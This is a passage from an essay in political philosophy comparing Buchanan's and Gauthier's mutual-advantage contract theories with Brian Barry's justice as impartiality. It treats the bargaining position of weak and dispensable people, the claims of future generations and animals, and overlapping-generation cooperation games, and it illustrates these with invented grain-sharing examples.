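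Buchanan applies the same reasoning to people of very unequal strength. If the gap is wide enough, the strong may be able to eliminate the weak and keep the island for themselves. They may do better by letting the weak produce goods and then seizing nearly all of them. Both sides can then gain from a contract, because it saves the strong the effort of seizing goods and the weak the effort of hiding them. The weak agree to work for the strong, and the strong let them keep more than bare subsistence.

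Buchanan admits that this is a "somewhat tortuous interpretation of slavery", and he includes it to keep his analysis general, not to recommend it. But it is the same kind of contract as the others, since both sides prefer it to the natural distribution. He deliberately leaves out any moral inhibition that might restrain the strong, so nothing in his analysis counts against such a contract. The strong also offer it only because they want the labour of the weak. If they have no use for that labour, they have no reason to offer subsistence in exchange, and they may still have a reason to want the island to themselves.

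### When strength changes

People's relative strength can change over time. In the next chapter, *Continuing Contract and the Status Quo*, Buchanan supposes that A would get 10 units in the natural distribution and B would get 2. They agree to disarm, and each gains 5 units, leaving them with 15 and 7. Years later, A comes to believe that a fight would now leave each of them with about 6 units. He still has 15, but he sees that B has much less to fear from breaking the agreement. Buchanan thinks A may willingly accept a new division of 13 and 9 to make his position safer. If they started again from 6 each and split the gains from peace equally, each would get 11, so A keeps 2 units more if B accepts the new division.

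In Buchanan's example the stronger party's position weakens, but the same reasoning applies when it strengthens. Suppose that A would now get 14 units in a fight and B would get nothing. Under peace they still have 22 units to divide, 8 more than in a fight. If they split those 8 equally, A gets 18 and B gets 4. B has lost 3 of his 7 units although he produces as much as before and has broken no rule. A could grow stronger through a new weapon, a new ally or control of powerful AI.

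In a larger society, A and B would rely on a state to enforce the original terms. As long as the state can and will do this, neither has to give way when the other becomes stronger. Buchanan expects the state's willingness to fade as people's legal rights diverge from what they could keep in a fight, so on his account legal rights can protect people who have become weak, but not indefinitely. He uses this to explain why the heirs of rich families sometimes support redistribution. They know they could not defend their wealth themselves, so they have a selfish reason to give up part of it, even if they speak of justice and perhaps believe what they say.

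### Gauthier's masters and slaves

Gauthier refuses to use the outcome of a fight as the baseline for measuring gains. In chapter 7 of *Morals by Agreement*, he describes masters who live off their slaves but must spend a great deal forcing them to work. One master realises that both sides would gain if the masters put away their whips and the slaves kept serving them voluntarily. The masters free the slaves on these terms, but the former slaves then see that they had served only because of the whips, and they stop serving.

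If someone seizes what I have produced and then proposes a deal, Gauthier writes, "I may be compelled to accept, but I will not voluntarily comply" (quoted in the blog post *24. Morals by Agreement*, 2009).

How much each party gets from the bargain depends on the baseline, as an invented example shows. Suppose a master and a slave would each grow 6 sacks of grain if the other did not exist. By using force, the master gets 12 sacks, after paying for guards, and leaves the slave 2. If they worked together willingly, they would produce 20 in total. In a simple case like this, minimax relative concession gives each half of the surplus above the baseline.

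| | Master | Slave |
|---|---|---|
| **The master uses force** | 12 | 2 |
| **Each works alone** | 6 | 6 |
| **Bargain measured from the use of force** | 15 | 5 |
| **Bargain measured from working alone** | 10 | 10 |

If the parties measure the surplus from what each would have under force, it is 6 sacks and the slave ends with 5. If they measure it from what each would grow alone, it is 8 sacks and he ends with 10. His work and skill are the same in both cases, so removing coercion from the baseline is enough to double his share.

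The table also shows why the former slaves in the story stop serving. A slave who accepts the first bargain gets 5 sacks, but once the guards have gone he could walk away and grow 6. He has a reason to keep the bargain only if he expects the master to bring the guards back.

Gauthier thinks this threat is empty. In Torek's summary (*Liberties, Not Rights*, 1994), Gauthier argues against Buchanan that a return to fighting would benefit nobody, so rational people will not make concessions to avoid it. Gauthier adds that such concessions would reward predators and encourage others to use force before they negotiate. The second point is a good one, but the first holds only in some cases. If the slave walks away, the master can grow only 6 sacks alone but could have 12 by enslaving him again, so he has a reason to do it unless it would use up more than 6 sacks. Buchanan makes a similar point about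 his own two-person model, where a person whose partner breaks the agreement does better by returning to fighting than by tolerating the breach. The masters in Gauthier's story are foolish mainly because they gave up the means of enslaving people before making sure they would never need them.

The master also has no obvious reason to accept the second bargain, which gives him 10 sacks when he can get 12 by force. He would do better under fair terms only if the two of them could produce more than 24 sacks by working together willingly, since his half would then be more than 12. Willing workers are often more productive than slaves, and slaves who can run away or revolt are hard to control, so many masters may well have a selfish reason to deal fairly. But that reason depends on how much the slaves can produce and how hard they are to control. Gauthier accepts this early in the book. He says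 that between unequals, one party may benefit most from coercing the other, and that on his theory this party would then have no reason to refrain.

### The Lockean proviso

Gauthier's rule for clearing the baseline is named after John Locke, who held that a person may take land or goods out of the common stock only if he leaves "enough, and as good" for others. The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick thought this condition was meant to prevent anyone from becoming worse off. Gauthier thinks a flat ban on worsening other people's situations would be too strict, because sometimes a person can avoid doing so only by worsening her own. He therefore allows her to protect herself, as long as she causes as little loss as she can. He also applies the rule to everything people do to one another before they reach an agreement, not only to how they acquire property.

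Hubin and Lambeth (1988), in *Providing for Rights*, find Gauthier's clearest statement of his proviso in a ban on "bettering one's situation through interaction which worsens the situation of another". Gauthier compares each person's situation with a no-interaction baseline, which is how that person would fare if the other did not exist. A master is better off than his baseline and his slave is worse off than hers, so the master breaks the rule. Gauthier argues in the same way that each person has a right to use her own body and abilities and to benefit from what she produces with them. Someone who seizes a farmer's crop gains from the farmer's work and leaves the farmer worse off than if the thief had never lived.

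An action breaks the rule only if it both benefits one person and harms the other. In Gauthier's example, people fish along a river, and someone upstream dumps waste that kills the fish below. He harms the people downstream, but he would have dumped the waste even if they had not existed, and he gains nothing from their presence. As long as they have no other dealings with him, he has not taken advantage of them, and Gauthier's rule allows him to keep dumping.

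This matters a great deal to people whom others do not need. A powerful person who wants something from them, such as their labour or crops, usually has to use them to get it. But if she only finds them in her way, she may harm them severely and be no better off than if they had never existed. The rule was designed to prevent exploitation, so it does not cover much of the harm that people do to those they have no use for.

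Land is the clearest case. Suppose Dora lives beside the only spring in the valley, and Agnes drives her away and takes the spring. Agnes would have had the spring if Dora had never existed, so she has not bettered herself through Dora. Torek argues on these grounds that the proviso does not protect natural resources that someone happens to possess, though Gauthier thought he could derive exclusive land rights from it. Gauthier imagines a woman called Eve who encloses part of an island and farms it so well that everybody benefits. He claims that anyone who then restored common use would make others worse off to benefit himself. Torek replies that a person who takes some of Eve's crop and fully compensates her for her work and her plans has not made her worse off, so the proviso gives her no right to keep him out.

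Hubin and Lambeth find other gaps. They imagine a cruel slave owner whose slaves would otherwise belong to an even crueller neighbour. The slaves are better off than they would be without him, so by Gauthier's test he has not worsened their situation. They also imagine a father who raises his children to want nothing except to serve him. Gauthier measures how well off people are by how far they get what they prefer, and by that measure the children do well. Finally, the exception for self-protection has no proportionality limit, so a person may inflict a terrible loss on someone else to avoid a slight loss of her own.

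Gauthier could repair some of these faults by adding a limit of proportion and by comparing the slaves' situation with freedom instead of with life under the worse owner. Hubin and Lambeth think he was right to start the bargain from a situation in which nobody has violated anyone's rights, but wrong to derive those rights from the proviso. But a better list of forbidden harms would help Dora only if Agnes had a reason to apply it to her.

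### People with whom no bargain is in prospect

Suppose Dora wove her coat herself. If she had never existed, there would be no coat, so by taking it Agnes would better her own situation and leave Dora worse off, which the proviso forbids. The proviso also forbids taking the grain that Hume's weak creatures have stored for the winter, because they gathered it by their own work.

Torek reports, however, that Gauthier thinks accepting the proviso is rational only so far as people expect to benefit from cooperating with one another. Agnes expects no such benefit from Dora, so Gauthier has given her no reason to leave the coat alone.

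The example of the master and the slave gives the same result. Suppose the master buys machinery that does all the slave's work at no extra cost. The two of them then produce nothing together that the master could not produce alone, so there is no surplus for the slave to share. If the proviso still applied, the slave could at least leave and live on the 6 sacks he grows for himself. But the master no longer hopes to gain from the slave's cooperation, so he has no reason of Gauthier's kind to observe the proviso. The theory therefore gives him no reason not to take those 6 sacks as well, if he wants them and can take them easily.

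The proviso therefore leaves dispensable people without a share and without protection from harm. Someone who accepts that idle people have no claim on the harvest may still be appalled that weak but hard-working people have no claim to what they have made if their neighbours can manage without them.

Agnes may still have other reasons to leave the coat alone. She may like Dora, or worry that Bert will hear about the theft and wonder what she would do to him. A careful person might also avoid making an enemy of anyone who could later become useful or dangerous. But none of these reasons comes from the proviso, and the last has little force when everyone knows that a person's condition is permanent.

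Buchanan and Gauthier thus reach similar conclusions about the people with the least power. If people have nothing to offer and cannot resist, the strong have no reason to disarm in Buchanan's theory or to observe the proviso in Gauthier's. The two disagree about terms between parties who have some use for each other, and for the slave in the table this is the difference between 5 sacks and 10.

### Whether the baseline already contains morality

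Vanderschraaf objects that Gauthier's baseline already contains some of the morality that the bargain was supposed to produce. People begin bargaining with rights to their bodies, their labour and much of what they have made, and they have already agreed not to exploit one another, so it is unsurprising that they reach a fair agreement.

Lehning points out in *Right Constraints* that in Gauthier's theory rights are the basis of the agreement, not something the parties agree to. He also quotes Gauthier's remark that fair procedures lead to an impartial outcome "only from an impartial initial position". That is a sensible view of fairness, but Gauthier promised to derive morality from rational choice, and a slave owner who doubts that he should be impartial will also doubt that he should bargain from an impartial position.

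Gauthier answers that accepting the proviso is rational for people who want others to cooperate with them willingly. If the slaves refuse all terms that reflect the use of force, the masters must offer better ones or go without willing service. But the masters can just as firmly refuse all terms that ignore their strength, and if both sides hold out, they lose the surplus. Koons (1994), in *Gauthier and the Rationality of Justice*, treats the definition of fairness as a coordination problem, in which people need to settle on the same standard. Rationality may require both parties to find some common standard without requiring them to choose the one Gauthier prefers. A standard that ignores force has the advantages of being simpler and giving nobody a motive to arm before negotiating, but the strong would still have to give up a good deal to adopt it.

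Narveson instead defends the proviso as the core of the social contract, not a condition that people must meet before they make one. In his view, everyone agrees above all to stop making other people worse off, and they can arrange any further cooperation by private deals. This avoids Vanderschraaf's objection, because the ban on harm results from the agreement. It also obviously appeals to anyone whom others could rob or kill.

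In Narveson's version, people who do well by using force still need a reason to agree. Buchanan's thief would not agree to live on his own 3 sacks, and A had to pay him before he would stop stealing. A master who gets 12 sacks from his slave would want to be paid too, and the slave would end up buying his freedom with his own grain. Dora's position is worse, because she was never able to harm Agnes and so can't offer to stop. As a term of the contract, the proviso protects only people whose agreement somebody wants. If it bound everyone before any agreement, it could protect Dora's coat, but Gauthier would then need a reason for Agnes to respect it that did not depend on what she could gain from Dora.

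## Barry's objection and his theory of justice as impartiality

Brian Barry, a British political philosopher, thought people can have reason to treat someone justly even when they have nothing to gain from her. On his view, Agnes should leave Dora's coat alone, even though Dora has nothing to offer in return, because Agnes could not justify herself to Dora if she took it. According to Times Higher Education's *Liberty, neutrality, equity* (1997), Barry saw justice as an impartial concern for other people that does not depend on our needing them.

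Barry developed this view over about twenty years. His essay "Circumstances of Justice and Future Generations" (1978) dealt with justice between people whose lives never overlap. *Theories of Justice* (1989) contrasted theories based on mutual advantage with theories based on impartiality, and *Justice as Impartiality* (1995) set out his own theory. He applied it to the environment in a 1997 essay. Weale (2010), in *Brian Michael Barry*, reports that Barry once called himself "essentially a counter-puncher", and Barry reached his own theory largely by working out what was wrong with its rival.

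### The people left out

Barry's first objection is that mutual-advantage theories exclude some people from justice entirely. If justice requires a rough equality of power, as Hume and Rawls thought, the living can owe none to people who will be born centuries from now. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* cites Barry in explaining that the power of the living over future people is permanent, whereas power among people alive at the same time can shift, since a weak group may find allies or grow rich. Someone born in 2300 will have to live with whatever we do to the climate and will never be able to punish us for it.

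Nielsen's (1994) sympathetic account of Barry's argument, *Justice as a Kind of Impartiality*, adds young children, people with severe cognitive disabilities and anyone else who is utterly powerless. None of them can retaliate against people who harm or neglect them.

Barry discusses animals in *Why Not Noah's Ark?* (1989), a section of *Theories of Justice*. He argues that if morality is a practice of mutually advantageous restraint, humans cannot have direct obligations to spare animals suffering. By "direct" he means obligations that protect animals for their own sake, not merely as a by-product of protecting human interests. People can train some animals to obey rules and benefit from doing so, but Barry thinks it would be anthropomorphic to treat the animals' obedience as their side of a bargain.

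Barry is objecting here to theories that derive all of morality from mutual advantage. The objection does not apply to Hume, who thought that humanity forbids cruelty to creatures outside justice. Barry came to hold a similar position. In *Sustainability and Intergenerational Justice* (1999, a reprint of the 1997 essay), he remarks that even his wide conception of justice rules out obligations to animals. So he cannot object to mutual-advantage theory merely for leaving animals outside justice, though his objection still applies to Gauthier, who placed them outside a morality tied to mutuality and offered no other morality to protect them.

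Some theorists try to protect outsiders by relying on the sympathies of the people who make the agreement. Rawls did this for future generations by assuming that the contracting parties care about their descendants, but he treated cruelty to animals as a wrong outside the theory of justice. Barry noticed a strange result of combining the two positions. If the present generation cared nothing for its remote successors, its only reason not to poison the planet for them would be that it could hardly do so without also hurting future animals.

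In the agreement imagined by the American philosopher David Richards, people choose rules that protect animals because they know that humans generally sympathize with them. Barry answers that these people should know only what is true, and that sympathy for animals varies greatly between times and places and goes mainly to pets. Most of the suffering that modern societies inflict on animals is a side effect of the pursuit of "profit or publication". People can cause it without being cruel, just as Dora could starve without anyone wishing her harm.

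### Unequal terms for those inside

Barry's second objection concerns people who do have something to offer. As Weale explains, Barry thought that mutual-advantage theory lets people use the advantages they start with to get better terms. To take an invented example, suppose a landowner and a labourer can grow 20 sacks of grain together. Without an agreement, the landowner would have 8 sacks and the labourer 2. They split the surplus of 10 equally, so the landowner gets 13 and the labourer 7. If the labourer's own small plot fails, he would have nothing without an agreement. The surplus is then 12, and an equal split gives the landowner 14 and the labourer 6. The labourer does the same work but gets less for it because he needs the agreement more.

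Gauthier's proviso does not help the labourer, because the landowner did not cause the crop to fail. The proviso corrects the baseline for the effects of force but not for the effects of need.

Barry also discusses Braithwaite's case of Luke and Matthew, in which Luke gets the smaller share under both Nash's rule and Gauthier's because open conflict would hurt him more. That gives Luke a good reason to settle, but it is hard to see why it should entitle him to less.

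A mutual-advantage theorist cannot simply add a rule that ignores such differences in power. Nielsen quotes Barry's explanation that people who got less than their power could win them "would have an incentive to seek to upset" the agreement. If the landowner and the labourer had agreed on 13 and 7 before the crop failed, the landowner would now have a reason to reopen the agreement. Buchanan had also described agreements being reopened when power shifts, and thought a realistic theory of law should expect this. Barry thought it showed that such terms are not what we mean by justice, since a just claim should not shrink because its holder has become easier to defeat.

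A defender may reply that driving a very hard bargain is rarely profitable, because desperate people make unreliable partners. Nielsen calls this "a rather chancy empirical claim". People who face starvation may rationally accept subsistence wages, send their children to work, or even sell themselves into slavery, and a secure ruling class may profit from such arrangements for a long time. He adds that their profitability is irrelevant, because they would be unjust even if both sides gained.

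### Whether self-interest can keep the agreement in place

Barry also argued that mutual-advantage theory is inconsistent. Cross (2001), in *A Theory of Impartial Justice*, explains that Barry asks three questions about any theory of justice: what motive people have for behaving justly, what makes a set of rules just, and how the two answers fit together. In mutual-advantage theory, the motive is self-interest and the just rules are those that benefit everyone. Barry thinks these answers conflict, because self-interest leads a person to make the agreement but later gives him a reason to cheat.

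Barry rejected a mixed theory, *justice as reciprocity*, on similar grounds. In this theory people genuinely want to act fairly, but the rules are still those that mutual advantage produces. Since those rules can be plainly unfair, wanting to be fair gives people no reason to follow them. The labourer in the example might well be fair-minded and still see no reason to respect a contract that pays him less because his crop failed.

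Gauthier replied in *Impartiality, Neutrality and Justice*, a 1998 collection of essays on Barry's theory, again relying on his argument that it is in a person's interest to be a constrained maximizer. In the same collection, Jonathan Wolff argued that some cheating does not matter unless it spreads, and that whether it spreads is a question of fact. He also saw no reason why a theory of justice should have to cover motives. Wolff (1996) had earlier asked whether we should want a single theory to prevail over the others.

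Cross is right that it would be strange to decide what justice is by finding out how many people cheat. The instability argument is probably Barry's weakest objection, and he does not need it. If Gauthier is correct and everybody keeps agreements that leave some people destitute, the agreements are perfectly stable, and this makes the position of the destitute worse. Cross sees a deeper reason for Barry's interest in motives, which is that Barry expects justice to get people to do things that self-interest would not. Barry was willing to call mutual advantage a "kind of justice" because it limits what people may do, a concession Cross compares to agreeing that a child's plastic hammer is a hammer.

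### Hume's conditions as an explanation of history

Barry sees some merit in Hume's view of weak creatures. He suggests reading Hume's circumstances of justice as a theory of when moral constraints will be effective in practice. Read this way, he thinks, the account has "impressive explanatory power". It explains why victorious armies have traditionally killed, raped, enslaved and robbed the people they defeated, why European settlers came close to exterminating the native peoples of North America and Australia, and how human beings have treated other animals. In each case one side could do as it liked without much fear of the consequences.

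But explaining why people ignored a claim does not show that nobody had one. A historian may say that settlers drove a people off their land because the people were too weak to stop them. If Hume's conditions also mark the limits of justice, that weakness means the settlers did them no injustice. Conquerors could then escape the charge of injustice by making their victory complete. Barry therefore sharply distinguishes what people would rationally agree to for mutual advantage from what can withstand impartial appraisal. The settlers' strength affects what terms they need to offer, but the people they drove out have no reason to accept that strength as a justification.

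Hope (2010), in *The Circumstances of Justice*, disputes Barry's reading of Hume, arguing that Hume does not build a conception of justice as mutual advantage into these conditions. Brandstedt (2015), in *The Circumstances of Intergenerational Justice*, accepts Hume and Rawls's broader idea that what justice is depends on the context. Barry could accept much of this, since the rules that suit a prosperous society may well be useless on a raft after a shipwreck. He objects to one of the conditions, rough equality, because it makes a person's claims depend on her ability to enforce them.

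Barry's historical explanation also has exceptions, including one he gives himself. He knew several philosophers who became vegetarians after reading Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation*, though no animal could reward them for it or punish them if they refused. Such cases show that moral argument can sometimes restrain people who have nothing to fear. But Barry's other examples suggest that it often fails when a powerful group has a lot to gain.

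Barry was also struck by how good people are at inventing justifications for cruelty, from religious doctrines to "scientific" racism. He found this even more discreditable than the cruelty itself. But it is also evidence that people care about justifying what they do, since conquerors who cared only about power would not have needed a theory. These conquerors had no wish to justify themselves to the people they conquered, and Barry's own theory requires that kind of justification.

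### Terms that no one could reasonably reject

*Justice as impartiality* is the view that rules are just if no one, whatever their bargaining power, could reasonably reject them as terms of free agreement. Barry adapted this test from Scanlon. He imagines that everyone who will live under a set of rules meets to choose them. They want to further their own aims, but they also want principles that others with the same motive could accept. Anyone may veto a proposal on reasonable grounds. Threats to walk away have no effect, because a person's ability to manage without the others does not justify giving them worse terms.

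The people in Barry's meeting know their talents, beliefs and place in society, unlike those behind Rawls's veil of ignorance. Barry agrees with Gauthier that people who know nothing about themselves cannot really make an agreement. He also wants each person to be able to object on her own behalf. Cross gives the example of a system that benefits 95 per cent of people at the expense of the other 5 per cent. Even if it produced a larger total of benefits than any alternative, the 5 per cent could veto it.

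This procedure rests on three moral premises. Human beings are fundamentally equal. Those who would get least under an unequal arrangement must be able to see a justification for it. And telling people who do badly under a policy that others are doing very well does not justify the policy.

Weale finds three main grounds for a veto in Barry's examples. People may reject an arrangement that leaves them in absolute deprivation, or one that treats them much worse than others, such as the establishment of one religion over the rest. They may also reject one that prevents the government from taxing people to provide public goods, since without taxes free riders would leave the cost to everyone else.

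The first of these grounds is enough to protect Dora. Agnes can object that she would have 1.5 fewer sacks of grain if Dora were fed, but she would still have more than she could grow alone, and Dora would die without the food. Dora can therefore reasonably reject an arrangement that leaves her out, and it is hard to see how Agnes could reasonably reject one that feeds Dora.

The test is less helpful in deciding how much each person should give. Bert, who has about half as much grain as Agnes, might propose that she give 2 of the 3 sacks Dora needs and he give 1, leaving her with 11 and him with 6. It isn't clear whether Agnes could reasonably reject this. Gauthier's formula at least produces a number, but only for people with something to contribute.

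Barry knew that imagining a meeting would not settle everything. Weale points to two methods in *Theories of Justice* for finding out what people could reasonably reject. One is to ask whether anyone could reasonably accept a given practice, which is enough to condemn slavery and apartheid but not much more. The other is to look at actual societies and ask which come closest to what Barry calls the *circumstances of impartiality*. In such a society, political groups represent every section of the population, and people can debate public questions openly and have some sense of one another's needs. People are likely to recognise what justice requires under these conditions, but those who live without them still have claims of justice. Hume's circumstances of justice, by contrast, require people to be roughly equal in power before justice can apply to them.

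Barry's theory requires impartiality in the rules of a society, which everyone must be able to accept, but not in all the choices people make in daily life. People could reasonably reject a rule that forbade them to choose their own friends or to favour their own children over other people's. Barry also leaves many questions to ordinary politics. In his view, justice requires a modern society to provide health care, education and social security, but permits it to organise them in many ways and at different levels.

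### What the living owe to future people

Barry's 1997 essay, which the lecture notes *Brian Barry, Sustainability and Intergenerational Justice* outline, starts from the fundamental equality of human beings. Nothing in that premise mentions when people live, so Barry concludes that principles of justice valid among the living also apply to their dealings with future people. He derives four:

- People must have equal civil and political rights, unless those who get less give their well-informed assent.
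- Unequal outcomes are acceptable if they result from people's own voluntary choices.
- Everyone's vital interests, such as food, clean water, housing, health care and education, take priority over anyone's less basic wants.
- People may depart from what the first three principles require if everyone will benefit.

The principle of equal rights applies only among people who live at the same time. Barry thinks it would be absurd to complain that women a hundred years ago had fewer rights than women today, but not absurd to complain that they had fewer rights than the men of their own time. The other principles also apply across generations. Future people cannot be responsible for the physical condition of the planet they inherit, so it would be unjust to leave them a worse one. Their vital interests matter as much as ours, and distance in time, like distance in space, is no reason to discount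 them.

Barry keeps mutual advantage as his fourth principle but places it last. He measures gains from what each person would have under the first three principles, whereas Gauthier measures them from what people would have without one another, which for Dora is nothing. Barry's baseline already includes enough for Dora to live on, so an arrangement that left her with less would not be to everyone's advantage.

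Barry then argues that the living should sustain the opportunity for future people to live good lives by their own standards, with prospects no worse than ours. He rejects the idea that they need only be able to satisfy their wants as well as we satisfy ours, because they might learn to want very little. They might be content to walk on artificial grass among plastic trees while electronic birds sang overhead, and Barry cannot help thinking that something horrible would have happened to them. He also thinks it would be presumptuous to preserve only the conditions for the kind of life we happen to value.

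These answers are not easy to combine. Barry counts unspoiled nature as part of what matters and wants to keep mountains free of quarries and ski slopes. But his theory of justice is meant to be neutral between different ideas of a good life, and some people would rather have the ski slopes. His best defence is probably that leaving a mountain alone keeps more choices open, since later generations can still build on it but cannot restore a summit that has been mined away.

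His treatment of population is more doubtful. He argues that the living owe future people equal opportunities, assuming there will be no more of them than there are of us. He thinks later generations should bear the consequences if they choose to grow. But nobody chooses how many other people are born in her generation. A child who goes hungry in a crowded world is no more responsible for its population than for its climate, so the reasons for protecting her from our pollution seem to apply equally to her grandparents' decisions about how many children to have.

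Barry expects the living to fall far short of what justice requires, and sees no risk that they will do too much. He also worries that future generations might have enough resources overall while many people still go without, because injustice within one generation almost inevitably leads to injustice within the next. He therefore argues that people in rich countries should do the most, by cutting back to improve the prospects of future people in poor ones.

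He calls such measures a requirement of justice, not optional benevolence. He disagrees with the nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill, who held that an injustice must wrong some "assignable person". Barry rejects that condition because nobody can yet say who future people will be.

### Whether the theory assumes equality

Barry's critics say that his theory relies too heavily on the word "reasonable". The philosopher Richard Arneson argues that Barry's test amounts to telling people to follow the moral rules supported by the best moral reasons. Weale calls the imagined meeting an "unnecessary theoretical epicycle", because it yields only what Barry has already put into it. If it is unreasonable for Agnes to let Dora starve, this is presumably because Dora's life matters more than a sack and a half of grain. Anyone who knows this doesn't need the imagined meeting to conclude that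 Agnes should help her.

Cross reports Barry's reply that the meeting is only a way of organising an argument, and that we could do everything it helps us to do without it. Barry also explains that he assumes the people in the meeting share a standard of reasonableness, since they could not otherwise agree. Cross adds that the standard has some content. Barry thinks that no view of the good life is certain enough to impose on others, so people who want to agree cannot reasonably insist that the rules favour their own religion or ideals. This works well for disputes about religious freedom, but it does not tell Agnes and Bert how to share the cost of feeding Dora.

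Another complaint is that what counts as reasonable varies between cultures and so cannot support a universal theory. *The Role of Political Argument in Justice as Impartiality* (2015) answers that Barry's theory is universal in one sense and compatible with a weak form of relativism in another. In *Justice as Something Else*, the economist Anthony de Jasay complains that modern theorists keep presenting justice as something other than justice. His examples include both minimax relative concession and terms that nobody can reasonably reject.

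The philosopher Matt Matravers argues that Barry can defeat mutual-advantage theory only by relying on a strong commitment to human equality. Barry accepts this, replying that his book is about what follows for people who already believe in fundamental equality. This is a large concession, because someone who denies that Dora is Agnes's equal can accept every step of the argument and reject the conclusion. But Gauthier's proviso raises a similar difficulty, and Barry at least admits that he starts from a moral premise.

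### People who cannot agree to anything

Barry criticises mutual-advantage theory for excluding people who cannot bargain, but infants and people with very severe cognitive disabilities cannot take part in a reasonable discussion either. The Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka, whose argument Nielsen reports, thinks that emphasising agreement creates some of the same problems as emphasising bargaining power. Either kind of theory may leave out those who most need protection.

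Scanlon answers that justifying something to a being makes sense if the being is conscious, and that the capacity to feel pain is evidence of consciousness. Kymlicka thinks this is mistaken, because a baby feels pain but cannot understand a justification. In his view, we owe things to the baby because its life can go well or badly, and we would owe them even if nobody could speak for it. He concludes that justice fundamentally means giving equal weight to everyone's interests, and that agreement is valuable only so far as it helps us do this.

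Barry's discussion of animals suggests how he could respond. He points out that the original position, Rawls's imagined meeting, has never taken place and never will, so it is a mistake to worry about who could speak at it. If people not yet born can have representatives there, so can a day-old baby. He sees no reason in principle why a monkey or a dog could not have one too, and jokes about holding the negotiations aboard Noah's Ark.

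This reply includes the baby in the scope of justice, but the ability to agree then no longer decides who has a claim. Something else must decide who gets a representative, and for Barry it is the equality of human beings. This puts him very close to Kymlicka, and the agreement serves mainly to check whether a rule gives proper weight to each person's interests. Barry also needs to explain why equality stops at the human species, and he criticises Richards for drawing the line there without a good explanation.

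### Moral intuitions and the demands of reason

Gauthier's doubt about moral intuitions poses a dilemma for critics who find it intolerable to exclude disabled people. Their intuition is unnecessary if rational choice supports it, and Gauthier sees no reason to obey it otherwise.

Barry prefers to start from conclusions rather than premises, asking, "What are the weakest premises from which we can derive these conclusions?" His example is Singer's case against cruelty to animals. Singer holds the highly controversial view that everyone must maximise total welfare, but giving animals' interests almost any weight at all is enough to condemn much of what happens on farms and in laboratories. Barry remarks that when philosophers try to condemn bear-baiting by imagining how they would feel if they were bears, the conclusion seems "firmer than the supporting reasoning".

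This method makes Barry's case about Dora much easier to accept. Someone who believes that her life has some importance of its own has enough reason to think it wrong to let her die for the sake of 1.5 sacks, even without believing that she is Agnes's equal in every respect. The objection that mutual-advantage theory abandons the helpless needs only this weaker premise, although settling the fair terms between the landowner and the labourer may require full equality.

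Gauthier rejects even the weaker premise unless someone can derive it from rational choice. Nielsen recognises that an appeal to everyday morality begs the question against people willing to give much of it up. He recommends testing moral convictions against general principles and against what we know about people and societies, and revising whichever fit badly. This removes some prejudices, so it partly answers Gauthier's worry that ordinary morality is a ragbag. But it still begins with convictions that Gauthier would want to derive, such as the belief that slavery is wrong.

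But Gauthier's starting point is open to the same kind of challenge. He takes it as obvious that pursuing one's own ends is rational and that caring about impartial justification is not. Barry replies that this is pure assertion, and that one can just as well assert that it is rational to care about what one can defend impartially. He admits that he cannot prove this, but he thinks nearly everyone cares about defending their actions without simply appealing to power. So Gauthier asks his readers to give up a widely shared conviction about helpless people because of a view of rationality that fewer people share.

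A thoroughly selfish person may still ask why she should care. Barry replies that it is "an absurd demand" that a theory of justice "pick people up by the scruff of the neck" and force them to behave justly regardless of what they want. His theory is for people who already wish to live in a society whose members all freely accept its rules. The philosopher Diemut Bubeck objects that it will work only among people who are used to restraining themselves for moral or religious reasons. That prediction seems correct, and Barry's own examples of conquest show how easily other motives can override the wish to justify oneself. But the prediction doesn't show that people who lack this wish do nothing wrong.

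Gauthier addresses selfish people directly, but neither his theory nor Barry's could persuade a selfish Agnes to spare Dora's coat. On Barry's theory, though, Dora still has a claim against Agnes, and Bert would have a reason of justice to help Dora enforce it, even though he too has nothing to gain from her.

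## Whether future generations can have any hold over the present

Barry held that justice covers future people, although they can never reward or punish us. Gauthier's theory could not allow this, and when he placed the unborn "beyond the pale" in *Morals by Agreement*, he seemed to exclude them from justice. Yet later in the book, he denies that his theory lets the living ignore their distant descendants. He argues that self-interest can connect people who will never meet, because everyone's life overlaps with the lives of older and younger people.

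### The chain of overlapping lives

Because generations overlap, old, middle-aged and young people deal with one another, which Gauthier describes as a "continuous thread of interaction" from the remote past to the far future. A woman who agrees terms with her elders knows that she will later need similar terms from people younger than herself, and that they will need them from people younger still. If her elders use up everything worth sharing, she will have nothing to offer her juniors, so she has a selfish reason to object.

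The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius (1999), in *Mutual Advantage Contractarianism and Future Generations*, illustrates the idea with a family. You expect your daughter to look after you when you are old. She expects your nephew, who is not yet born, to look after her, but she knows he will do it only if he has £10,000 in the bank. Unless you set that money aside for him, she will save for her own old age instead of spending her time and money on you. If paying for care would cost you more than £10,000, you lose by keeping the money. Your nephew can therefore punish you, in a sense, even if you die before he is born.

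Your daughter carries out the punishment for her own sake, so the nephew gets what she needs him to have, which may be much less than he could fairly ask for.

The chain also has to start somewhere. Constrained maximizers cooperate only with people who will cooperate in return, and the philosopher Kevin Sauvé argued that this rule fails between generations because, if each generation saves for the next only when earlier generations have saved, "none will ever save". In *Intergenerational Cooperation and Distributive Justice* (1997), Joseph Heath tried to answer Sauvé and give Gauthier's chain an exact form.

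### A cornfield and four generations

Heath treats generations as players in a game that continues indefinitely as players die and others replace them. Arrhenius gives a simpler version. People live for eighty years, and a new generation is born every twenty years, so four generations are always alive, each represented by one person. Every twenty years, each of the four decides whether to help in a shared cornfield. If *x* people help, each helper gets 2*x*, and anyone who refuses gets 2*x* + 3.

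| People who help | Each helper gets | Each person who refuses gets |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | – |
| 3 | 6 | 9 |
| 2 | 4 | 7 |
| 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 0 | – | 3 |

In this four-player prisoner's dilemma, each person gets 1 more by refusing than by helping, whatever the others do. But if everyone refuses, they get 3 each, when they could have had 8.

People can escape it by making their help depend on what others have done. Under the *trigger strategy*, a person helps in each of the first three periods of her life and refuses in the last. If anyone refuses before old age, everyone refuses from then on. The others tolerate refusal by the old because they cannot punish people who will be dead by the next period. At any time, three people help and get 6 each, and the oldest gets 9. Over a lifetime, a person gets 6 + 6 + 6 + 9 = 27.

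Someone who refuses in her first period gets 7 instead of 6, but cooperation then collapses and she gets 3 in each remaining period, for a total of 16. Refusing a little later is also a mistake. If she refuses in the third period, she gains 1 then but loses 6 in the fourth.

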